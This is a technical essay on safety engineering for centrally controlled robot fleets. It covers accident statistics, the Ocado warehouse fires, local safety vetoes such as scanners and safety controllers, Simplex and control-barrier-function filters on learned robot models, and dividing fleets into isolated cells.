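In the United States, 84 workers died in 2024 in incidents with forklifts, order pickers or platform trucks, according to the National Safety Council. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 9,050 forklift injuries in 2017 that kept someone off work. Of these, 1,850 involved pedestrians, who missed a median of 20 days of work, compared with 13 for all forklift injuries. Neither source counts driverless trucks separately.

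Deaths involving robots are much rarer. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) cites 41 in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Of these, 34 involved stationary robots and 24 happened during maintenance, according to the Holmes Safety Association (2023). The paper also found 1,076 robot-related injury claims in Ohio over 20 years. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. One worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and the vehicle's wheel ran over his hand.

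Robots also change the injuries people suffer while doing their own work. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes research by Brad Greenwood and two colleagues on 141 Amazon warehouses. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more minor ones. Minor injuries may increase because the remaining human tasks become faster and more repetitive.

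A lifter can injure someone by moving when it should stand still. In 2015 a worker at a US water bottling company heard the alarm of a driverless forklift that had detected an obstruction. Investigators believe he bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the sensor's view, to pull away a piece of plastic. He had not pressed the emergency stop, so once the plastic was gone the forklift started moving again by itself, and the forks came down and crushed him. Schoonover and colleagues report that the manufacturer's instructions required an emergency stop before anyone removed an obstacle.

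A fleet could repeat that accident on a larger scale, even though no server sent a wrong command in it. After a fleet-wide stoppage, many people may be reaching into robots to free them. If the server comes back and restarts every robot, they are all at risk at once. A safer design would require someone next to each robot to confirm that it is clear before it moves.

Dropped loads can be worse than collisions. A 500 kg pallet three metres above the floor has about 14,700 joules of potential energy (mass × 9.8 × height), nearly nine times the kinetic energy of the moving carrier. A wrong command that tilts the forks or withdraws them too early will drop the pallet on anyone below, even if the forklift is standing still and its scanner is working properly.

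Patient lifts raise a person in a sling, and they become dangerous when that person can fall. Britain's medical device regulator received 78 reports of falls and similar incidents between 2011 and 2014, including three deaths and nine severe injuries, according to an alert republished by NHS England (2019). The causes included slings of the wrong size, badly fitted straps and too few carers. Mechanical faults also cause falls. The FDA's *Mobile Lift Component Recall* concerns a connector that could seem latched, hold the patient's weight for a while and then let go. Its maker, Baxter, reported one death and three serious injuries in 2025.

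A lift that fails to lower can also be dangerous. In a 2018 report reproduced by NELP, a US workers' rights group, a lift got stuck with a care-home resident in the sling and allegedly began to tilt as staff tried to lower it. The FDA's *TPLC* database of device reports lists 88 reports of unintended movement, 97 of battery problems and 30 of mechanical jams in battery-powered and manual lifts between 2021 and 2026. Falls appear in 480 reports, while about 2,000 mention no symptoms. The annual total rose from 438 in 2025 to 1,459 in 2026, which could reflect a change in reporting as much as a change in safety.

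A carer beside the patient normally operates the lift, so these figures are weak evidence about central control. But a hospital might reasonably want a server to lock any lift that has missed its inspection, which British rules require every six months. A lock that took effect during a transfer would leave the patient hanging in the air, so it should prevent staff from starting another transfer but always let them lower the patient. A diagram in the FDA's safety guide shows an emergency release on the lift itself, which a remote lock should not be able to disable. If a hospital had bought 40 lifts together, their inspections could also fall due on the same day, and the server could lock all of them at midnight.

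### Vehicles

Moving vehicles killed 14 workers in Great Britain in 2024/25, according to *124 workers killed in work-related accidents in 2024/25 (RIDDOR)* by HSE, the national safety regulator. The consultancy Cardinus (2026) puts the figure at 24 for the following year, when only falls from height killed more workers. The numbers are small, so the increase may be due to chance.

Collisions vary widely in severity across vehicle fleets. A car at 50 km/h would transfer nearly 90 times as much energy to a standing person as the warehouse carrier would. Slow machines can still be dangerous if they climb onto someone or carry blades, as the Yarbo mower showed. A falling drone can cause a serious injury even though it is light.

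A stationary vehicle has no kinetic energy, but it can block an exit or hold up an ambulance, as a Waymo car did in San Francisco. The person it endangers may be a patient several kilometres away, beyond the range of the car's sensors. For this kind of harm, where the car stops matters more than how well it brakes. A hazard analysis should therefore list what a vehicle could block as well as what it could hit.

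Indoors, too, a two-metre map error can move a cart's parking place from an alcove to the front of a fire door. The cart would harm nobody on an ordinary day, so staff might not notice the mistake until they had to evacuate the building.

### Fires in a crowded fleet

A hazard that is negligible in one robot can be significant across a fleet of 1,000. Suppose one battery charge in ten million starts a fire, and each robot charges ten times a day. A single robot would then start a fire about once in 2,700 years on average, but the fleet would have one about every 2.7 years. If someone sent the whole fleet a charging setting that made fires ten times as likely, it would have one about every 100 days.

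Two fires at warehouses of the British grocer Ocado show how much the damage from one robot can vary. Both warehouses stored groceries in a dense block called a grid, with robots driving on top.

At Ocado's Andover warehouse, a robot caught fire while charging at 1:41 am on 5 February 2019. An electrical fault in a charging unit set light to the robot's plastic lid, according to BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* (2019). The automatic detection system missed the fire, and an engineer noticed it at 2:15. Staff tried to put it out themselves and switched off the sprinklers for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. They called the fire service about an hour after the fire started, according to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019).

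Firefighters could not reach the fire deep inside the grid, and after four days the building was a total loss. Four firefighters needed treatment for minor smoke inhalation, but no Ocado staff were hurt. About 100 residents had to leave their homes because of a cylinder of toxic ammonia on site. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* reported that Ocado put the cost at £100 million and planned to cut 400 jobs.

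The fire at Erith, in London, started on 16 July 2021, when three robots collided. About 100 firefighters attended (London Fire Brigade, 2021), and around 800 staff left the building. Nobody was injured. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) put the damage at less than 1% of the grid, and the site was operating again two days later. Ocado credited fire protection it had added after a 2019 safety review.

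A charging fault reportedly started the Andover fire, and a collision between three robots reportedly started the one at Erith. Nobody has established a server failure in either case. Ocado did not explain why the robots collided, so a routing error is possible, as is a worn wheel or a faulty brake. The fires are therefore evidence of the hazards of packing many battery-powered robots together, not of the risks of central control. They also suggest that containment can matter more than the cause, since both fires began with a few robots but only one destroyed the building.

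### A hypothetical hospital

A hypothetical hospital uses one server to run 20 delivery carts, two disinfection robots and a driverless forklift in the basement store. At 5 pm the server's disk fails, and staff restore it from the previous night's backup. Every robot reconnects and every status light turns green, but the server's records are most of a day old.

A hospital's server might list a side room as empty because it was empty last night, even though a patient moved in this morning. The server then sends a disinfection robot to the closed door. If a cleaner has to check the room before starting the robot, the mistake wastes a few minutes, but if the server can start the robot itself, the patient's safety depends on the robot's motion sensor.

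The central server may list a rack space as free when a forklift has already filled it. If the forklift pushes a second pallet into that space, the first could fall into the aisle behind. A sensor on the forks should detect that the space is full. A fence around the rear aisle would protect people even if the sensor failed.

Eight carts are carrying medicines that staff ordered during the day. The restored server has no record of these orders, so the carts stop, and their drawers stay locked because the server can't confirm who may open them. A technician with an override key needs ten minutes to reach and open each cart. Three of them hold medicines that patients need within the hour.

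The technician can open six carts in an hour. If she doesn't know which ones are urgent and opens them in random order, the chance that the first six include all three urgent carts is 20 in 56, or about 36%. So there is about a 64% chance that at least one urgent medicine is late, even though every cart has behaved as designed and none has touched anyone.

The hospital could avoid all three problems by keeping the robots still after a restore until staff have compared the server's records with the building. That would delay the other deliveries too, so the wards would need people to carry medicines in the meantime. A less disruptive precaution for the locked carts is for the pharmacy to keep a printed list of what each one is carrying, so that the technician can open the three urgent ones first and finish them in half an hour.

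## Safety functions on the robot that can refuse a central command

In the hypothetical hospital, a motion sensor or a sensor on the forks could still have prevented an injury after the server came back with old records, because neither used them. A protection like this is a local veto if it lets the robot or a person beside it refuse or stop a central command, and the centre cannot override the protection. Many warehouse robots have safety functions that come close to a veto, but a buyer can easily miss the details that determine whether they qualify.

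### From the scanner to the motor

The MiR250, a warehouse carrier from the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), is a fairly typical example. Its laser scanners sweep a beam parallel to the floor and measure the distance to whatever it hits. If something unexpected appears in the protective field, a set area around the robot, the scanners signal a safety controller, a small computer that runs a short, fixed program. A parts list from MiR (2023) shows this controller as a separate unit from the robot's main computer, so a crash in the main computer need not affect it.

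The safety controller also monitors speed, because a faster robot needs more room to stop. According to MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection*, the robot has several protective fields and uses larger ones as it speeds up. For most faults, the controller cuts power to the motors at once, and springs close the brakes. The main computer then cannot drive the motors, whatever orders the fleet manager sends.

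The table gives five of the robot's safety functions, from MiR's *Safety functions overview*.

| Function | What triggers it | What lets the robot move again | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Someone presses an emergency stop button | Releasing the button, then pressing Restart on the robot | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Person detection | An object enters the protective field | Nothing further, once the field has been clear for 2 seconds | 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ |
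| Overspeed | The robot exceeds its set speed | Pressing Restart on the robot | 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Speed monitor | A drive wheel exceeds 0.3 m/s while the protective fields are off | Pressing Restart on the robot | 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Manual stop | Someone presses the stop button on the control panel | Pressing Restart on the robot | 4.29 × 10⁻⁶ |

The stop button on the control panel has a dangerous failure rate nearly 80 times that of the emergency stop, so a person in danger should use the emergency stop.

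Omron makes the same distinction for its LD robots. After an emergency stop, a person has to press a button on the robot, while after a scanner stop, power returns to the motors automatically two seconds later. Automatic restart keeps traffic moving, since most stops are for someone walking past. But a person can still be in danger when the scanner no longer detects anyone, as the worker under the driverless forklift was in 2015.

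### Four conditions for a veto

The centre must not be able to switch the safety function off. Operators can mute the MiR250's protective fields, for example so that it can drive close to a shelf, and the robot may then move at up to 0.3 m/s without detecting people. If an order from the fleet manager can trigger the muting, the centre can in effect switch off person detection. The lower speed reduces the harm from contact, but at 0.3 m/s the 1,500 kg carrier from the earlier example would still put about 3 joules into a standing person's leg, nearly six times the limit for a brief blow.

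The centre must also be unable to loosen the safety function's limits. A server may lower a robot's speed below what the safety controller permits, but it should not be able to raise the permitted speed or shrink a protective field. Over-the-air updates can undermine this condition, because an intruder who has the maker's signing keys could replace the safety controller's program. Requiring a technician to connect a cable or turn a key at each robot makes updates slower, but it stops anyone from changing every robot's safety program at once.

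Only someone at the robot should be able to reset an emergency stop. Under VDA 5050, a robot reports whether an active emergency stop needs acknowledgement on the robot or is a facility-wide stop that staff acknowledge remotely. Remote acknowledgement is convenient after a fire alarm has stopped 300 robots, but it does not protect a person reaching into one of them. The Yarbo mower would not meet this requirement if, as Makris claimed, a remote command can release its emergency stop.

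Finally, the safety function has to work without a network. A red button that sends the server a request to stop the robot is not a veto, because it does nothing when the server is down or controlled by an intruder.

A buyer can check the last two conditions in a few minutes by pressing the button and trying to restart the robot from the fleet manager, then switching off the Wi-Fi and pushing a box into the robot's path. The first two are harder because the buyer has to know every way a setting can change.

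### How much room a stop needs

A robot travels at full speed until its brakes engage, then slows down. If *v* is its speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking rate, its stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s that takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 1.9 m to stop, with 0.75 m covered before it starts to brake and 1.125 m while braking. The table shows what happens if its protective field reaches exactly that far and conditions then change.

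| Situation | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching a person 1.9 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s, normal floor | 1.9 m | Stops in time |
| 1.5 m/s, slippery floor that halves the braking | 3.0 m | About 1 m/s |
| 3 m/s, normal floor | 6.0 m | 2.9 m/s |
| 0.3 m/s, normal floor | 0.2 m | Stops in time |

If a server doubled the robot's speed and the field stayed the same, the robot would hit the person at almost full speed. The safety controller therefore has to measure the speed itself and choose the field to match, instead of accepting a figure from the main computer. It doesn't measure the floor's friction, however. MiR guarantees that the robot will stop within the field only if the load, its centre of mass and the floor's friction are within specification, so a robot ordered to carry too heavy a load could fail to stop within the field, and the safety controller might not refuse the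 order.

The calculation also assumes that the person stands still. If someone walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the two meet about 0.6 seconds after the scanner detects the person, when the robot has barely begun to brake. The field has to be much longer to protect people who walk into the robot's path, which causes more unnecessary stops.

### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions from a to e. The grade depends partly on the rate of dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to act when needed. The ranges in the table come from Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, and the last column applies them to a fleet that runs around the clock.

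| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, one robot | Average time between failures, 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 10 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 33 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 33 to 100 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 hours |

MiR rates its person detection at performance level d. At 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, a single robot would lose this function about once in 155 years, but in a fleet of 10,000, one robot would lose it every five or six days. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because an injury also requires a person to be in the robot's way before a test or inspection finds the fault. Large fleets therefore benefit more from frequent testing than a single robot does.

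Besides the failure rate, the level depends on how the circuit is built, how well it detects its own faults, and how its designers guard against software errors and common-cause failures, according to a guide from IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers. MiR's emergency stop has a failure rate in the range for level e, but the company gives it only level d.

Even so, the level describes only one machine. A draft technical report from ISO on calculating these rates assumes that parts fail at a constant rate and includes a beta factor for failures with a common cause. That factor covers parallel channels inside one robot, such as two circuits that can each cut the motor power, but not the same fault in 10,000 robots.

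A software error in the safety controller has no constant failure rate. It has no effect until certain conditions arise, and then it affects every controller in those conditions. The standard, ISO (2023), covers such systematic failures in a separate clause. Suppose a timer in the safety controllers overflows after 1,000 days of continuous running and blocks the scanner's signal. If an operator switched on all its robots on the same day, they would all lose person detection together while keeping their level d rating. Simple programs reduce this risk because engineers can test and review them much more thoroughly than a learned model.

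### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

A scanner stop can only halt the robot, but a robot often needs a gentler response, such as slowing down or returning to its path. The Simplex architecture allows such responses by pairing a complex controller, such as a neural network, with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller normally drives the robot. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the robot reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover.

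The backup is a different kind of program from the neural network, so it is less likely than a second copy of the network to have the same design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex (2026)* points out. Simplex also removes the need to verify the neural network itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models (2026)* describes such verification as still infeasible for realistic systems.

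Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system on a small rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. They divided one computer board into two isolated parts. One part ran the neural network and had a camera and an internet connection. The other, the safe part, had no internet connection and was the only one that could read the laser scanner and drive the motors, so every command from the neural network had to pass through it. As the rover neared an obstacle, the safe part limited its speed first to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s. If the rover got closer still, the safe part stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop.

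When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe part triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an intruder who doubled the neural network's speed commands. The rover swayed, but the safe part slowed it near the walls and it finished the corridor without a collision. The attack was mild and used a channel that the researchers had built for it. They did not test whether an intruder could break the isolation between the two parts.

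A controller's verification covers only a mathematical model of the robot. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters on a robot designed to deliver parcels on pavements, which had to stay within 1 m of its path. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor predicted whether the simple controller could still recover. In simulations that matched the mathematical model, looking one step ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs, despite injected steering faults.

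The same setting let the real robot stray as far as 11 m. The monitor switched too late because of wheel slip and sensor errors, which the model left out. The table totals the results for all the controller settings and curves that the researchers tested.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Interventions by the simple controller | Breaches of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
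| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network drive the robot around an urban test track, with the monitor predicting 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs the robot strayed by at most 0.41 m, and the simple controller took over about once per run, for roughly a second. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average, so computing time is hardly an obstacle. It is harder to choose a margin large enough for floors and loads that the engineers have not tested.

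### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function corrects individual commands instead of replacing the controller. Engineers define a safety margin *h*, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle beyond a minimum gap. The robot is safe while *h* is at least zero. A filter admits only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a constant that the engineers choose. The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, so the condition limits how fast the margin may shrink, and the limit becomes stricter as the margin gets smaller. With α at 0.5 per second, a robot with a margin of 4 m may approach at up to 2 m/s. At 1 m it may approach at 0.5 m/s, and at zero it may not approach at all. The margin can therefore shrink no faster than *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), which never reaches zero.

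If a requested command breaks the condition, the filter sends the closest command that satisfies it. A robot arm heading for a cup may then move around it instead of stopping.

The guarantee holds only if the machine can carry out the corrected command. A robot that follows the limit exactly must brake at α*v*. The robot in the stopping example can brake at 1 m/s², so at 1.5 m/s its α can be at most about 0.67 per second. At that value, it must start slowing when the margin is 2.25 m, twice its minimum braking distance. A higher α would let it stay fast for longer but would eventually require harder braking than it can manage. Jäger and colleagues list other weaknesses. Conflicting constraints can leave no admissible command, small fluctuations near the limit can make the corrections switch rapidly on and off, and finding a valid *h* for a complicated machine remains an open problem.

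### Trials on learned robot models

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested a barrier filter on a real robot arm with two vision-language-action models. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle blocking the direct path. Each model attempted each task 20 times in each set-up. The arm hit the obstacle in every attempt without the filter and in none with it. The table shows how often the arm completed the task.

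| Model and task | No filter, always with a collision | Filter | Filter and more varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65–75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75–90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70–90% |

The filter alone made π0.5 almost useless, because the corrections pushed the arm into positions that were not in the model's training data. Training the models on demonstrations that reached the goal by several different paths solved most of this problem, but the filter was still needed. Without it, the retrained π0.5 avoided the obstacle in only 65% to 80% of attempts at the sponge task, and in 35% to 50% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

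This filter protected only the end of the arm. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extended the protection to the whole arm and anything it holds. In 1,600 simulated attempts, the new filter raised the share without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the share that completed the task from 49.1% to 55.5%. An earlier filter avoided collisions in only 73.0% of attempts, but it completed the task without a collision in 54.4%, compared with 52.1% for the new filter. The new filter therefore prevented many collisions mainly by letting the arm fail its task safely. That is worthwhile near people, but an operator who counts only finished tasks would see no reason to pay for it.

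Wilkinson and colleagues also demonstrated the filter on a real arm, which moved a banana into a bowl twice without a collision while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. This demonstration did not measure a success rate.

Some hazards are hard to express as a distance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function (2025)* describes a filter that learns its safety margin from data and uses it to keep a real robot arm from spilling a bag. Without the filter, the arm spilled the bag every time. A learned margin can handle more kinds of hazard, but it can also be wrong in scenes unlike its training data.

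None of these filters is yet a local veto in the strict sense, because they depend on cameras or other sensors without a safety rating and on ordinary computers, which an update or an intruder could change. Some also rely on neural networks to identify objects. Wilkinson and colleagues use one to mark the object the arm should pick up, so the filter does not treat it as an obstacle. If the network marked a hand by mistake, the filter could ignore the hand. For now, such filters are best used alongside a safety-rated scanner and a separate safety controller.

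### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the motor power is nearly always a good response for a warehouse cart, but it can be a poor one for machines that would fall, block fast traffic or leave someone suspended in the air. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes that such machines instead switch to whichever state carries the least risk in the task at hand.

A driver travelling at 100 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 106 m to stop. If a robotaxi has stopped in the lane behind a bend and the driver first sees it from 80 m away, the driver hits it at about 64 km/h. The cars that stopped in fast lanes in Wuhan created this kind of danger. The usual fallback is to pull over, which requires working steering, brakes and sensors, and a program that can find a safe place to stop. Such a program is far more complicated than one that only brakes, so it is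 harder to verify. The car must still be able to stop in its lane as a last resort.

A humanoid robot falls if its motors lose power while it is standing. If it weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass is 0.8 m above the floor, the fall can release about 470 joules, twice the kinetic energy of the running four-legged robot in the earlier example. Safety engineers distinguish between cutting the power at once, stopping under control before cutting it, and stopping with the power left on. A humanoid needs to stop under control, whether or not its power is then cut. It could put down its load, kneel and then switch off its motors. Like the balance control that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the kneeling routine should run on the robot itself, since the robot may need to kneel because it has lost its connection.

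A patient lift, by contrast, has brakes that can hold the patient in the air without power, so its fallback, like the inspection lock discussed earlier, has to let the carer lower the patient by hand. Lowering the patient automatically would be unsafe because the bed or chair may no longer be underneath.

In all three cases, engineers have to choose the fallback before the fault occurs and store it on the machine. They also have to protect it as carefully as an emergency stop, because an intruder who could trigger the kneeling routine in 500 humanoids would stop a factory without breaking any safety limit.

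### What a safety function can miss

A scanner protects only against what it can detect. MiR's *General safety precautions* states that the laser scanners are the robot's only safety-rated sensors and scan a single horizontal plane. They cannot reliably detect a forklift's forks or an empty pallet. The protective fields also do not account for people's feet, so MiR tells staff to wear safety shoes.

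A laser scanner also cannot tell whether a sprayer is releasing the right chemical or whether the wind is carrying it towards a footpath. A sprayer needs its own way to refuse a command, such as an onboard wind gauge and a valve that springs shut when the wind is too strong or the power fails. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) identifies a similar gap in a design for robots that follow plans from a language model, where no independent component checks whether an instruction makes sense before it reaches the motors.

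Intruders can also attack the safety controllers. In 2017, intruders used malware now known as Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were separate from the ones that ran the plant and were meant to shut it down before a dangerous condition developed. The intruders tried to alter them, but some controllers detected an inconsistency and shut down part of the plant. Nobody was hurt, and the shutdown led investigators to the malware.

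The case involved a plant rather than a fleet, but it shows that a separate controller gives little protection if an intruder can reprogram it over a network. The risk is greater for a fleet, because an attack that works on one safety controller will probably work on every other of the same type. A physical switch that blocks reprogramming is a strong defence if staff return it to the locked position after maintenance.

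The most ordinary threat to a veto is probably a person who finds it a nuisance. According to MiR (2023), the MiR250 needs a corridor 1.45 m wide with its default settings, but only 0.9 m with a smaller footprint and muted protective fields. A manager with aisles 1.2 m wide can widen them, do without the robots, or mute the fields at no cost.

Nesti and colleagues faced the same pressure in their two-metre corridor, where larger side zones would have caused the rover to make many false stops. They kept the zones small and considered this safe because the neural network could not request more than 1 m/s. Their simulated intruder then doubled the requested speed. The rover still finished safely, but a safety zone is there to restrain the controller, so the zone's size should not depend on the controller working correctly.

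Makers can reduce the temptation by allowing muting only where the robot needs it. For example, the safety controller could permit muting only while a sensor on the robot detects a marker at a loading station, and would end it after a few seconds. The robot could then squeeze into the station, but neither a manager in a hurry nor the fleet server could switch off its protection in the aisle.

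## Dividing a fleet so that one fault cannot reach every robot

A safety function can keep a robot from hitting someone, but it can't keep deliveries going when a server crashes or an intruder orders every robot to stop. To limit that kind of damage, an operator has to divide the fleet into parts that don't depend on each other. The operator can divide networks, credentials and command rights, which is called segmentation, and can also give groups of robots their own fleet managers or different software.

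| What the operator divides | Faults that stay in one part | Faults that can still reach every part |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | An intruder or a flood of messages in one zone | A bad update that arrives over a permitted connection |
| Credentials and command rights | A stolen robot key or staff password | A fault in the service that issues them |
| Fleet managers | A crash, an overload or a wrong map | A bug in the program that all the managers run |
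| Software or models | A bug or blind spot in one version | An error that all the versions contain |

### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards on the security of industrial control systems. One part, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), requires designers to assign everything in a system to a zone or a conduit. A zone is a group of equipment defined by risk, function, location or a similar criterion. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connect two or more zones and share security requirements.

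The standard covers the separation of business systems from control systems, and deals separately with safety equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices, and devices that connect through outside networks. A mobile robot fits several of these categories because it is wireless, carries a safety controller and may report to its maker's cloud. A warehouse could put its office computers in one zone, the fleet manager in a second, the robots on each floor in a zone of their own, and the safety controllers in another. The conduit between the order system and the fleet manager would carry jobs one way and completion reports the other, and a firewall would block everything else.

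In its advisory on Aethon's hospital robots, CISA recommended isolating control networks from the business network. This would have kept an intruder on an office computer away from the robot server, but the server would still have lacked permission checks. CISA added that a VPN, an encrypted connection for remote access, is only as secure as the devices that use it.

Segmentation often fails through ordinary mistakes. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), joint guidance with other US agencies, warns that staff can misconfigure a network or write an access rule that permits too much. Someone can also carry an infected memory stick into a zone that has no outside connection. The guidance recommends that each zone be able to run its essential functions on its own, which for robots would mean having a local fleet manager, map and login.

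Cutting off a zone during an attack can also cause harm. If a hospital isolates its robots, they may lose contact with the lifts and stop in front of them. CISA advises organisations to decide in advance when to disconnect systems and who may do it.

### Separate credentials and command rights

Each robot, server and staff member needs a separate credential with only the permissions their work requires. The account that dispatches robots needs permission to send routes but not to install software. The account that installs software doesn't need permission to start motors, and a technician on the third floor doesn't need to command robots on the fourth. With these limits, someone who steals one password can give only some kinds of command to some of the robots.

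CISA advises against connecting the login systems of office and control networks, because attackers can use a shared login to cross from one to the other. An intruder could also use a shared login to cross between two groups of robots.

Strict permissions can be dangerous if they lock out someone who has to free a patient or open a medicine drawer. CISA therefore treats emergency access as essential and suggests "break-glass" accounts, which work for a limited time and leave a detailed record. A single account with access to every robot would defeat the purpose of dividing the fleet, so each group of robots needs its own.

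### Ten cells of 100 robots

A cell is a complete copy of a control system that serves one group of users or robots and shares nothing with the other copies. The idea comes from cloud computing. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) compares cells to a ship's watertight compartments and reports that the company's teams have used them for more than a decade.

The earlier fleet of 1,000 robots stops completely once in 100,000 hours (11 years), and its five rescue staff can together recover 30 robots an hour. If the operator divides the fleet into ten cells of 100, and each cell's fleet manager fails as often as the single one did, some cell will fail about every 14 months. Each failure stops 100 robots instead of 1,000, and staff clear it in 3 hours 20 minutes instead of 33 hours. There are ten times as many failures, but each loses a hundredth as much robot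 time, so the total loss falls by nine-tenths.

This works only for faults that stay inside a cell. The table shows what happens if some of the faults hit all ten cells together.

| Share of faults that hit all cells | Average time between fleet-wide stops | Robot-hours lost to control faults in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | No such stops | 1,700 |
| 1% | 1,100 years | 1,800 |
| 10% | 110 years | 3,200 |
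| 50% | 23 years | 9,200 |
| All | 11 years | 16,700 |

In every row but the first, the largest possible loss is still 1,000 robots. Even when only 10% of faults cross between cells, those faults cause more than half of the lost time. Once a fleet has cells, removing a shared link therefore often helps more than making the cells smaller.

A fleet divided into cells also needs more robots than a single pool. Suppose there are ten cells, each using 80 robots on average, and random variation in each cell's demand has a standard deviation of about 9. To cover demand two standard deviations above average, each cell needs 98 robots, or 980 in all. A single pool would need about 857, because a busy area could borrow robots from a quiet one.

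AWS recommends dividing a system into cells at the points where its parts interact least, and keeping each cell small enough to test at full load. For robots, the best boundary is usually a wall or a floor. If two cells share an aisle, neither fleet manager has the other's right-of-way decisions, so robots from different cells may block each other. A shared lift still needs a controller that admits one robot at a time. AWS advises keeping any component that serves all the cells as simple as possible.

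AWS cautions that cells are meant to limit damage, not to take over a failed cell's work. Suppose a job with a malformed weight crashes the first cell's fleet manager. If the order system then sends the job to the next cell, that cell's manager will crash too, and the one job could bring down all ten cells within minutes. The order system should set a job aside after the first crash.

### Finding the links that remain

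Even a company with long experience of using cells can overlook or knowingly accept a shared dependency, such as the central database behind AWS's October 2025 outage.

To find shared links, an operator can list everything each cell needs to start, run, stop, restart and receive new software. The list should include electricity, clocks, lifts and people as well as computers. Anything on the lists of two or more cells is a shared link. For each one, the operator asks what happens if the cells lose it, and what happens if it is wrong or an intruder controls it.

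| Shared link | If the cells lose it | If it is wrong or an intruder controls it | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login service | Robots and staff can't reconnect after a restart | One intruder can command every cell | A separate login service in each cell |
| Signing key | Updates stop, but the robots keep working | Every robot accepts hostile software | Several signers, and updates to one cell at a time |
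| Cloud region | Every fleet manager there stops | Every cell may receive false data | Fleet managers in the building |
| Learned model | Robots without their own copy can't plan | Robots misread the same scenes | Local copies and a second model |
| Clock | Times drift apart slowly | Robots may reject valid orders as out of date | A backup clock and a limit on sudden changes |
| Order system | Cells run out of work | The same bad job reaches every cell | Checks on each job inside the cell |

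The two questions can have very different answers, as with the signing key. A backup protects against loss but may copy incorrect data too.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying in advance, for each thing a robot depends on, what the robot may still do without it. An operator can test this by disconnecting one cell from everything outside it for a shift, with staff standing by. The operator should also restart the cell while it is disconnected, because some links matter only at start-up. This test shows which connections a cell needs, but to learn how it reacts to false information, engineers have to give a test cell a wrong time or an old map.

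A shared expiry date can also stop every cell at once. If technicians set up all ten cells on the same day, the robots' security certificates may all expire on the same day a year or two later. CISA generally considers digital signatures safer than full encryption for control equipment, partly because with signatures an expired certificate doesn't have to halt operations. An operator who needs encryption can at least give each cell's certificates a different expiry date.

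### Limits on fleet-wide commands

Some links have to stay, because a maker has to update its robots and an operator may have to recall them. A cap can limit how many robots a command reaches in a given time. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 robots, and an unusual command, such as one that changes speed limits, can go to only 50 of them every ten minutes. If staff notice a problem and halt the command after 15 minutes, it has reached 100 robots instead of all 1,000. The damage depends on how quickly someone notices. The command would still reach the whole fleet in just over three hours, so the cap is little use against a fault that appears after three days. A staged rollout with longer pauses is better for that.

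The cap has to limit the number of robots commanded, not the number of messages sent, because one message to a shared channel could command all 1,000. It also has to be enforced outside the central server, because an intruder who controls that server could remove it. Each cell's broker could enforce the cap.

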